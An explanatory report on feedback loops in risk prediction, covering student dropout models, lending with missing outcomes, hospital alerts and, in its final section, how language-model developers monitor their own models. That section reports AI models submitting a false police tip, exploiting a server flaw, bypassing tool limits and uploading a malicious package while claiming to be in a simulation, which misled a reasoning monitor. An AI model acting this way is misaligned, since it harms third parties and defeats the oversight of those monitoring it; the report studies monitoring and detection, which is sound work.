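The optimal prediction isn't always good for students. Suppose 80% of a group would leave without help and 50% with it, and the college helps students whose predicted risk is at least 60%. The most accurate prediction that leads to help is 60%, with an average squared error of 0.26. A prediction just under 60% has an error of about 0.20, because the students then get no help and an 80% dropout rate is easier to predict than a 50% one. A college that chose predictions only for their accuracy would leave these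 students without help.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. They call the distribution ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models θ and θ′. W is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Two properties of the loss also matter. It must curve upwards around its minimum by at least an amount γ, and its slope must not change faster than a rate β as the data or the model changes. Retraining converges if

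ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If any of the conditions fails, in some cases retraining never converges.

For the squared error of a single prediction, β and γ are equal, so ε must be less than 1. This means that changing the predicted risk by one point must change the dropout rate by less than one point.

A college could meet this condition by giving help in proportion to the score. Suppose 50% of a group would drop out without help, and each percentage point of predicted risk brings enough help to lower that rate by half a point. The first prediction is 50%, and 25% leave. After retraining, the prediction is 25%, so the group gets less help and 37.5% leave. The next predictions are 37.5%, 31.3% and 34.4%, and they approach 33.3%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

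Liley and colleagues find a similar boundary in a model where higher scores always bring more help. Successive predictions swing above and below a single fixed point. If raising the predicted risk by one percentage point at that fixed point lowers the real risk by one percentage point or more, the predictions end up alternating between two values.

With a threshold, no value of ε is large enough to satisfy the condition. In the example, raising the prediction from 29.9% to 30% lowers the dropout rate by 25 points, 250 times the change in the prediction. Starting from 29.99%, the ratio is 2,500, and it grows without limit as the starting prediction approaches 30%. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues include an extreme version, in which a prediction of at least one half guarantees an outcome of 0 and a lower one guarantees an outcome of 1. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting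 0. Perdomo notes that the smoothness assumption rules out ordinary school practice, where counsellors often help students whose scores fall on one side of a fixed threshold.

Retraining may change who gets help more gradually across a whole college than within one group. If students' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, shifting every score by one point changes whether 1% of them get help. A simple model with a few weights could therefore reach stable scores even when a threshold decides who gets help. A flexible model that learns a separate risk for each small group could still keep switching groups between getting help and not getting it, with some gaining help as others lose it, while the college's overall dropout rate hardly changed.

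### Why a stable model can be a bad one

When help is proportional to the score, the stable prediction of 33.3% is perfectly calibrated. But 67 of the 200 students leave each year, compared with 50 if the college had kept its first model. The retrained model predicts a lower risk than the students would face without help, so they get less help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which treatment would cut a patient's risk from 50% to 10%. The score might settle at 30%, which leads to milder treatment than the untreated risk calls for.

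Retraining can also settle on a harmful prediction. If staff give up on flagged students and 60% of them leave, a model that predicts a 60% dropout rate for them is stable, because its prediction exactly matches the outcome each year.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues offer some reassurance by proving that every stable model is close to every optimal one when the data respond weakly to the model. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss changes when the data change. But if the loss measures only accuracy, a nearly optimal model is just one that predicts well the outcomes that follow from its own use.

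Perdomo shows that, even with a threshold, a model can always make forecasts that are accurate on average if its predictions can be partly random. In the student example, the college could give 40 of the 200 students a score just under 30% and the other 160 a score of exactly 30%. Half of the first group (20 students) and a quarter of the second (40) leave. That is 60 of the 200, or 30%, so the scores look calibrated to anyone who treats 29.9% and 30% as the same. But ten more students leave than if all 200 had scored 30%.

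His general method runs an algorithm that adjusts its predictions after each outcome, then chooses at random among the versions the algorithm has used. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outcomes. The method works however abruptly people respond to predictions.

However, a forecast that passes this test can be almost useless. In Perdomo's example, a prediction of 50% or less leads to an outcome rate one percentage point above it, and a higher prediction leads to a rate one point below it. The calibrated forecast mixes predictions of 50% and just above 50%, and its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Predicting 0% or 100% would give an error of only 0.01.

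### Predicting the outcome of each decision

Kim and Perdomo avoid the cycle by estimating what would happen under each decision. They study a special case called outcome performativity, with high school graduation as their main example. A student's characteristics x come from a distribution that the model cannot change. The school then makes a decision ŷ, such as whether to help, and the student graduates with probability p*(x, ŷ).

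For each of the 200 students in the earlier example, the chance of staying is 75% with help and 50% without it. Both figures stay the same whatever the college decides, so a model that has learned them does not have to keep adjusting to the college's decisions. The college can compare the two figures to decide whom to help, then use the one that matches its decision as the forecast.

Kim and Perdomo prove that one model can serve many aims in this way. A college can use squared error as its loss if it wants accurate forecasts, or 1 − y if it wants more graduates, where y is 1 for a student who graduates. The second loss ignores the accuracy of the prediction. They call a model a performative omnipredictor if it gives nearly the best decisions for every aim in a set. The model can be simpler than the real causes of graduation, as long as it is complex enough for the aims and decision rules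 being compared.

Their result doesn't require smoothness, so it covers thresholds. But the method learns from data in which the school made its decisions at random, such as a trial of tutoring. It also doesn't cover a college that rescores the same students each term, or cases where helping one student affects another, as could happen when tutoring places are limited.

### Retraining when some outcomes are missing

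Most of this theory assumes that the organisation sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender that retrains its model but sees repayments only from applicants it accepted. It shows that retraining on those applicants alone can go badly wrong even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour.

Their proof uses a population with two kinds of applicant: 90% have x = −1 and 10% have x = 1. Every applicant would repay. The model's score is θx, where θ is between 0 and some limit B, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0. If the model is trained on everyone's outcomes, the best fit is θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for every applicant. But if θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only the 10% with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model then predicts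 a 0.7% chance of repayment for the rejected 90%.

The example is artificial, because the score has no constant term and so cannot be high for both groups. But it shows that retraining on accepted applicants can put a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would give. More data of the same kind would not help, since the lender never accepts any applicant whose outcome could show that the model is wrong.

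Valdrighi and colleagues propose making cautious assumptions about the rejected applicants instead of ignoring them. The lender sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying. It then replaces the unknown loss with

ℓ(x, 0; θ) + log(exp(lΔ) + exp(uΔ))

where Δ is the loss if the applicant repays minus the loss if the applicant defaults. This is a smooth version of the worst expected loss that the limits allow. Accepted applicants keep the ordinary loss, because their outcomes are known.

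For a logistic regression, one round of this cautious retraining differs from retraining on complete data by at most

(R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

where R is the largest size of an applicant's characteristics and O is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a rejected one. The gap is therefore small if the lender rejects few people or can set narrow limits for them. If the gap in each round is at most κ, the model eventually stays within about κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the stable model, as long as complete-data retraining would converge. The theorem doesn't show that the cautious model itself settles down.

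Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method by simulating a lender over 400 rounds, with 100,000 applicants in each. They based the applicants on real credit scores and added a penalty for unequal treatment of Black and White applicants. Applicants' scores rose or fell after each round depending on the model and on how likely they were to repay. The lender narrowed its limits by assuming that applicants with similar characteristics have similar chances of repaying, which reduced the average gap between the limits for rejected applicants to 0.08.

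The cautious method ended closer to the stable model than any alternative that lacked complete data. Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further away, and a doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because a strict threshold leaves no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants.

These results are encouraging, but the lender in the simulation already knew the rate at which repayment chances change between similar applicants. Under a strict threshold, a real lender cannot learn this rate from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried estimating it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so even this method may need some randomisation. When they supplied a rate 50% too high, the distance from the stable model rose from 0.212 to 0.282. It fell to 0.159 with a rate 50% too low, although limits that are too narrow can invalidate the guarantee.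 The average loss was 0.336 in every case, so these distances made little practical difference.

### What this means for students

A college can use much the same mathematics if it treats Y(0) as the missing label for the students it helps. It knows more than the lender, because it sees how those students did with help.

For the 200 flagged students, the college can use the earlier range of 25% to 50% as its limits, which assumes that help never makes anyone leave and at most halves the risk. With these limits, the cautious loss gives a prediction of about 38%. That is below the true untreated risk but above the 30% threshold, so the students keep getting help and the next year's records lead to the same prediction.

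This success depends on the upper limit, because a college that wrongly assumed its help had no effect would set both limits at 25% and return to the cycle. The general guarantee doesn't cover the example, because it assumes that people respond smoothly to the model. In the lending simulation, applicants responded to their predicted chance of repaying rather than to the lender's yes or no.

### Whether any student system has shown such a loop

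No known study has measured a complete loop in a real student system. Such a study would have to show both that a model's scores changed students' outcomes and that those outcomes changed a later model's predictions for similar students.

Wisconsin comes closest, because its yearly models increasingly learned from students who had already received scores. This took years to begin, since a student scored in eighth grade in 2013–14, the first year with available scores, would graduate on time in 2018 and could first enter the training data for the 2018–19 model. By 2020–21, such students made up three of the five training cohorts. On the same schedule, the 2022–23 model would have been the first eighth-grade model trained entirely on scored students. That was the last full school year before the state withdrew the system.

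Any feedback loop in Wisconsin was probably weak. If the high-risk label raised graduation rates by 4.8 points, as the uncertain main estimate suggests, the training data for 2020–21 would have understated flagged students' untreated risk by about 3 points. Most flagged students would have kept the label, because their chances of graduating were well below the cut-off. Only students within about 5 points of the cut-off could have lost the label because earlier students like them had received help.

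The loop would also be hard to detect, because it would raise the predicted chances of graduating over time, and so would the rise in the state's graduation rate. When Perdomo and colleagues added students' old scores to a new prediction of graduation, they found no evidence that the scores had changed outcomes. Their method comes from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* treats the prediction as one of the causes of the outcome. Even a positive result would have established only that the scores changed outcomes, which is the first half of the loop.

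Wisconsin's schedule would slow the cycle in the student example without stopping it. Suppose each model learned from the cohorts of five to nine years earlier. The 200 students in each of the first nine cohorts would get help. In the tenth year, all the training data would come from students who had received help, so the predicted risk would fall to 25% and the help would stop. It would resume five years later, when the first results from students without help entered the training data. Few colleges would connect a rise in dropout with help that had worked nearly a decade earlier.

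Models for single courses are a better place to look for feedback loops, because their results arrive within months. The Australian university that e-mailed at-risk programming students in 2023 could have used that year's results to train its next model. But the e-mails probably changed few outcomes, so they would have caused little distortion. Help that has little effect would cause little distortion at any college, and the largest advising trial found no overall benefit. Loops may therefore lack documentation partly because the help rarely works well enough to cause one.

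A college that randomly withheld extra help from some students could measure how much past help distorts its model's predictions. It would fit one model to all its students and another only to those who got no extra help, weighted to represent everyone. If the first model predicted consistently lower risks for the next year's students, the difference would show the size of the distortion.

### Keeping past help out of the next model

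The simplest precaution is to log who received help and keep the scores that prompted it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that organisations may not record that an intervention took place.

The college can then use help as an input to the model. It fits the model with a column showing whether each past student received help, and scores current students as if they will receive none. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests something similar for loans, where a high interest rate can itself cause a default. A bank could predict the risk of default at a given interest rate. (This wouldn't deal with applicants who change their finances to get a better score.)

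An extra column works only if the data include similar students with and without help. The college could combine records from before it had a model, when 50% of the high-risk students left, with those from the first year of help, when 25% did. In the latest year alone, every high-risk student received help and 25% left, while no other students received help and 5% left. A model trained only on that year could estimate that tutoring raises the dropout rate from 5% to 25%. Its estimates could also be wrong if advisers chose whom to help for reasons the data don't record.

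Retraining on an untreated sample is more reliable. Suppose the college withholds help from a random 20 of the 200 flagged students each year and counts each of them ten times when it trains the next model. On average, 10 of the 20 leave, so the model estimates a risk of 50% and the flag stays on for the others. Withholding help leads to about 5 extra departures a year, compared with an average of 25 from the yearly cycle. Because the sample is small, there is about a 2% chance each year that 5 or fewer of the 20 leave, which would cause the next model to wrongly remove the flag. Combining several years of untreated students would make this less likely.

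A college that can't hold any students out could keep using its first model for a while instead of retraining it. This works perfectly in the example because the students never change. Since real students do change, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that an old score eventually becomes too inaccurate to keep. For a few years, however, an old model that still flags the right students may do less harm than a new one that rates students as low risk because similar students stayed enrolled with help.

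## Hospital risk models that change the outcomes they predict

No student system has a documented feedback loop, perhaps because help rarely changes students' outcomes. There is stronger evidence that hospital alerts change patients' outcomes. A hospital model uses test results, vital signs and medical history to estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or be readmitted within 30 days. Staff then examine and treat the patients with high scores.

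Medical Xpress' *AI can help doctors make better decisions and save lives* (2024) describes a study of an AI model at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Patients whose care team received the model's alerts were 43% more likely to have their care stepped up and significantly less likely to die. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite similar results for a sepsis model called TREWS, which led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths and organ failure. When such an alert prevents a death, the records show a high-risk patient who survived.

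### Retraining in a simulated intensive care unit

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated how those records affect later models. They used about 130,000 intensive care admissions, from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 and from five Mount Sinai hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They changed some of the recorded outcomes to imitate the effect of a model in use. For example, if a model correctly predicted a death, they might change the record to show that the patient survived.

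They varied how often this happened, from 5% to 75% of correct warnings. They also set each model's threshold so that it caught 90% of the patients who had the bad outcome, a share that doctors call sensitivity and that is also known as recall. Any loss of accuracy therefore shows up mainly in specificity, the share of patients without the bad outcome whom the model doesn't flag.

In the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston data into ten periods and retrained a model that predicts death after admission at the end of each one. In the second, Mount Sinai doctors used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and the researchers then built a model to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury can prevent a death, so use of the kidney injury model altered the death model's training data. Of 1,074 deaths in those data, 404 followed a kidney injury.

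| Scenario | Specificity if the model changes no outcomes | If 5% of correct warnings prevent the outcome | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model of death (average over all rounds) | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| Building a new model of death after a kidney model | 63% | 58% | 54% |

The first round of retraining caused much of the decline in performance. When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%. That drop in specificity means false alarms for 73 of every 100 patients who would survive, up from 56. Performance levelled off after another round or two. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as theory predicts.

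The third scenario used two models at once, one for kidney injury and one for death. When doctors act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, so the other prediction may no longer apply. Vaid and colleagues counted every such prediction as wrong. Acting on 10% of correct warnings invalidated 259 of about 23,000 predictions, while acting on 75% invalidated more than 12,000. Accuracy fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. To fix this, the researchers recommend recalculating every score after a change in treatment.

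The final version of the study appeared in a medical journal in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining and by 8% to 15% for the new model that predicts death, while accuracy fell by 1% to 28% when two models were used together. These are relative losses, so a fall from 44% to 27% counts as 39%.

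### Why the simulated losses may be too large

In Vaid and colleagues' figures for retraining, specificity fell by 12 points when the share of warnings that prevented a death rose from zero to 5%, but by only 7 more when it rose to 50%. These figures don't fit their statement that the loss was directly proportional to how much doctors used the model and how well it worked.

This is probably because the researchers also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients with low scores. To simulate this, they changed the outcomes of 1% of correctly unflagged survivors to death. Because most patients survive, these added deaths can outnumber the deaths prevented.

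Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them along with 360 of the 900 who would survive. If the hospital prevents 5% of the deaths among flagged patients, it saves four or five people. If neglect kills 1% of the 540 unflagged patients who would otherwise have survived, five or six more people die. These extra deaths are among patients with low scores, so the hospital has to lower its threshold to keep catching 90% of deaths. If deaths are spread evenly among the unflagged patients, specificity falls from 60% to about 39%. Without the neglect, it falls only to about 57%.

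Vaid and colleagues write that retraining damages a model even without neglect. But their main results include neglect, so those results are a poor guide to how much damage successful treatment alone causes.

They also tested two remedies. One adds a column recording whether doctors acted on a prediction, and the other drops patients whose doctors did from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. This is discouraging for colleges, because the simplest precaution they have is recording which students received help and using that as an input. But neither remedy can correct for neglected patients, because nobody records the neglect, so this test may be harsher than most real cases.

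### A live system in Toronto

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) starts with CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. The hospital needed to decide whether to retrain it. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians at the time and reviewing the patients' charts afterwards.

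Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed. The researchers simulated retraining with a range of values based on what they had seen. The simulated model closest to CHARTwatch catches 70% of bad outcomes, and its alerts prevent about 10% of those it catches.

With those values, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger fall, although they assumed that half as many correct warnings prevented the outcome. The Toronto estimate is more believable for an ordinary hospital because its assumptions come from one. However, the 10% figure depends on judging from charts what would have happened without an alert, which nobody observed.

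Colacci and colleagues warn that the losses add up over repeated retraining. If each round caused close to the maximum loss, five rounds would lower the AUC by nearly 0.1. In Vaid's simulation the loss levelled off instead, so it is unclear how far the performance of a model used for many years would decline.

The Toronto researchers also tried removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have prevented one. They report that this may help, but it can distort the predictions. In the example of 1,000 students, 50 of the 200 flagged students left despite getting help. Removing the 150 who stayed would leave only the 50 who left, so the next model would put the risk for similar students at 100%. Those students would still be flagged, but the probabilities would be useless, and retraining could never teach the model which of its flags were false alarms.

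### A harmful model with a rising AUC

Hospitals sometimes use a prediction to decide who should not get treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy, which can have severe side effects, for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has always treated everyone decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy.

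Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the example, it does nothing for the patients who still get it and would have helped those who no longer do. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients, the results could look like this:

| | Patients | Alive after six months if everyone is treated | Alive after six months under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 500 | 300 | 300 |
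| Fast-growing tumour | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The policy causes 100 deaths within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

As in the student examples, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on the old policy and on whether the new one favours patients with good or bad prospects. If the hospital had treated nobody and then offered an effective treatment to patients with good prospects, a rising AUC would have been a good sign.

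Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of patients and treatments. Even when the treatment helped patients on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Their proofs cover only a simplified setting, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is. Doctors do, however, use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressively treating patients who are expected to die soon.

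A calibration check would show that something had changed in the radiotherapy example, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving for six months and only 20% now do. But the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model. The updated model would predict 20%, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. The new model would be stable and perfectly calibrated, and none of its accuracy figures would show the harm.

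*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a risk model could change the outcomes it predicts if a hospital used it to allocate ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose the hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, and the model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure below that cutoff. Without ECMO, their survival rate may fall. If the technology then improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

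*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor predicted outcome. This is sensible if there are enough such patients. If doctors strictly follow a cut-off for treatment, there are none, and reweighting can't supply the missing data.

### Monitoring only the untreated patients

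A hospital also needs to know when a model is out of date. As with students, neither the full records nor the records of untreated patients alone give a reliable overall error rate or AUC.

Feng and colleagues instead monitor the outcomes of untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. If doctors start treating more of the patients with a 40% score, fewer of them remain in the data, but the rate of bad outcomes among those who remain need not change. Writing *s* for the score and T for treatment (1 if the patient gets it), this works if

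Y(0) ⊥ T | s

which means that, among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to how the patients would do without treatment. The method can also take account of other recorded factors that influence doctors.

Doctors often know something that the records don't, just as Georgia State's advisers did. For this case the researchers offer a weaker condition:

E[Y(0) | s] − E[Y(0) | s, T = 0] = h(s)

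The left-hand side is the difference between the untreated risk of all patients with a given score and that of the patients who actually go untreated. This difference can be large and can vary with the score, but it must not change over time.

Suppose patients with a score of 30% have a 30% risk of deteriorating without treatment. Doctors treat the sickest, so only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 30% and doctors still choose whom to treat the same way, the risk without treatment for everyone with that score must have risen by 10 points, to 40%. The hospital can detect the change without knowing the size of the original bias.

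Feng and colleagues detect it with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) control chart, which adds up the gaps between what happens to each untreated patient and what past results predict. Chance gaps tend to cancel out, while a lasting change makes the total grow. The researchers simulate many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed and set the alarm limit so that only a chosen share, such as 10%, ever crosses it.

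The alarm means that the relationship between scores and untreated outcomes has changed since the start. It doesn't identify the cause, and it can't show whether the model is helping patients. A model that was wrong by the same amount from the beginning may never trigger it.

When doctors follow the model closely, its failure can take longer to detect. In one simulation, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients. Detection took much longer because few of those patients went untreated. When risks changed as much for low-risk patients, following the model closely made little difference. Detection was also less likely if doctors changed how they chose patients just as the model began to fail, by 30% in the worst case tested.

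Feng and colleagues tried the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs, and replayed the records from December 2019 onward. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May.

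The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and may have affected their health. But the anaesthesia department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. That could have altered which patients went untreated, and this might have set off the alarm even if the model was still as accurate as before.

### Choosing what to monitor

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of monitoring a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Clinicians could book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. The researchers tested three standards: average accuracy, accuracy within particular groups of patients, and whether predictions were too extreme for any group. They tested each on ordinary records and on data in which chance partly determined who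 got an appointment.

They also tested a chart that ignored the effect of the appointments. It gave the fastest alarm when risk changed for all patients, partly because precision had already fallen when clinicians began using the model, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the check for overly extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting a real change. It compares each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the option they received, so it needs no weights and is less vulnerable to a lack of overlap.

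Randomising appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one, because most patients ordinarily had no appointment and randomising left fewer of them to observe. A hospital that wants to detect changes as early as possible may therefore do as well with ordinary records, if those records include the main reasons for treatment.

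### What regulators ask hospitals and developers to check

Regulators already expect developers to monitor medical AI after it goes into use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published monitoring principles in 2021. In 2023 it added principles for updates that developers plan in advance, which they can then make without a new approval each time. The European Medicines Agency also recommends planned monitoring. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed these documents and found that the monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance.

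In the radiotherapy example, a hospital could follow such guidance and still do harm. The model would pass a check of its AUC, and its calibration error could trigger a planned update that made the policy look right. Regulators know about at least part of the problem, since FDA scientists co-wrote both of Feng's studies, although the studies do not represent the agency's official views.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue for also monitoring treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is a start, but other changes at the hospital can affect them too. The researchers prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial would directly show the harm of the radiotherapy policy, because more patients would die under the caregivers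 who used the model.

A trial tests only the version of the model in use at the time. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, give conditions under which data from an earlier trial can be used to estimate the effect of an updated model, or at least to bound it. This could spare hospitals from running a new trial after every update.

### What hospitals can learn sooner than colleges

Hospitals observe outcomes much sooner than schools do. The models in Vaid's kidney study predict events within five days of admission, whereas Wisconsin had to wait more than four years to learn whether an eighth-grader graduated on time. A hospital can therefore notice a failing model within months. It can also retrain just as quickly on outcomes the model has altered, so a feedback loop that would take a school system a decade could develop in a year or two.

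Hospitals also keep better records of what they do than colleges. They log the time and dose of drug orders, while a college may have no record that an adviser phoned a student. But an order for antibiotics doesn't show whether the alert prompted it, and Toronto's clinicians had already expected more than a third of their alerts. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence care, because most corrections depend on that information.

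Hospitals' biggest disadvantage is that they can't ethically withhold some treatments, such as antibiotics for suspected sepsis, to find out how many patients would die without them. They can withhold the alert, though, if nobody yet knows whether it helps. As in a hold-out of students, patients in the comparison group would still get ordinary care, and the hospital could use their hidden scores to check the model's accuracy.

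Withholding alerts from a comparison group becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives, as there may be for some sepsis and deterioration models. The best time for a hospital to set up a comparison group is therefore before it introduces the model everywhere. Most colleges can still set one up after that point, because few have evidence that their flags keep students enrolled.

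## Language models judged on data from their own use

A hospital that wants to know how patients do without its alerts has to withhold the alerts from some of them. The developer of a language model, a program that generates text and can also operate other software, can instead run a copy of the model on the same request with the safeguards switched off.

Developers judge language models largely on data shaped by the models' own use, such as the conversations a monitor flagged or the ratings users chose to give. D'Amour's broad definition of selective labels covers both examples, but missing outcomes, prevented harms and badly chosen measures need different remedies.

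### Failures that nobody reviewed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

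Nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks. It had gone to spam, and Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required payment or a token, and bypassed limits on a web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

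The murder tip has the same selective-labels problem as bail decisions. Someone has to review an action to decide whether it was a failure, and a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts cannot read them all. The tip had no label until 28 September, so anyone counting failures before then would in effect have treated it as harmless.

Unlike a court, a developer can often recover the missing label by reading the saved transcript, which shows what the model did.

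After OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

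Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That is some evidence that the scan works, but four incidents is a small sample. A scan that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 70% would do so about 24% of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what those four looked like, so they may have been easier to find than any that remain undiscovered.

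The failures that a monitor misses can also be worse than the ones it catches. Anthropic ran the past incidents through a new type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It would have caught all but the one that most concerned the company, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was working in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. An estimate of severity based on that monitor's flags would have left out the worst failure.

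The usual remedy is to review a random sample of what the monitor did not flag, but when failures are rare, the sample has to be very large. Suppose agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor flags 1,000 actions, including 60 of the harmful ones. Reviewers can calculate the 6% precision from the flagged actions alone. To measure recall, they need to find some of the other 40 harmful actions, which are scattered among 999,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 has a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. A college can use a sample of a few hundred students because a tenth or more of its students leave.

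Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily from actions that scored just below the monitor's threshold. The developer sets the sampling probabilities, so it can weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as a college can after a weighted lottery for tutoring.

Published failure rates depend on the same unknown recall. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of safety results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring pipeline found attempts to circumvent restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (model responses). If the pipeline catches half of these attempts and its flags are correct, the true rate is twice the rate it found.

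### Incidents that safeguards prevented

A safeguard can also stop a harmful action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The incident count therefore includes only the treated outcome and omits the untreated one, which is the harm that might have followed without the block. The alerts do show which cases the classifier treated, though.

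Such safeguards could have reduced the count of cybersecurity incidents from three to one or zero without any change in the models' behavior. The tests behind those incidents ran without the protections in Anthropic's public products, which is normal for tests of this kind. Anthropic later tried several protections on the saved transcripts of the three main incidents. The classifiers that ship with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and those in its programming tool Claude Code would have blocked two.

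Anthropic faces this problem when it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about what the models can do covertly, how much harm their known faults are likely to cause, and how far safeguards would limit the damage. The company rated the overall misalignment risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document.

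METR's reviewers thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it.

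What would make a low incident count rise depends on why it is low. The number of incidents equals the number of harmful attempts, times the share that would succeed without safeguards, times the share that safeguards fail to stop. In the invented figures below, three developers each have one incident per million tasks.

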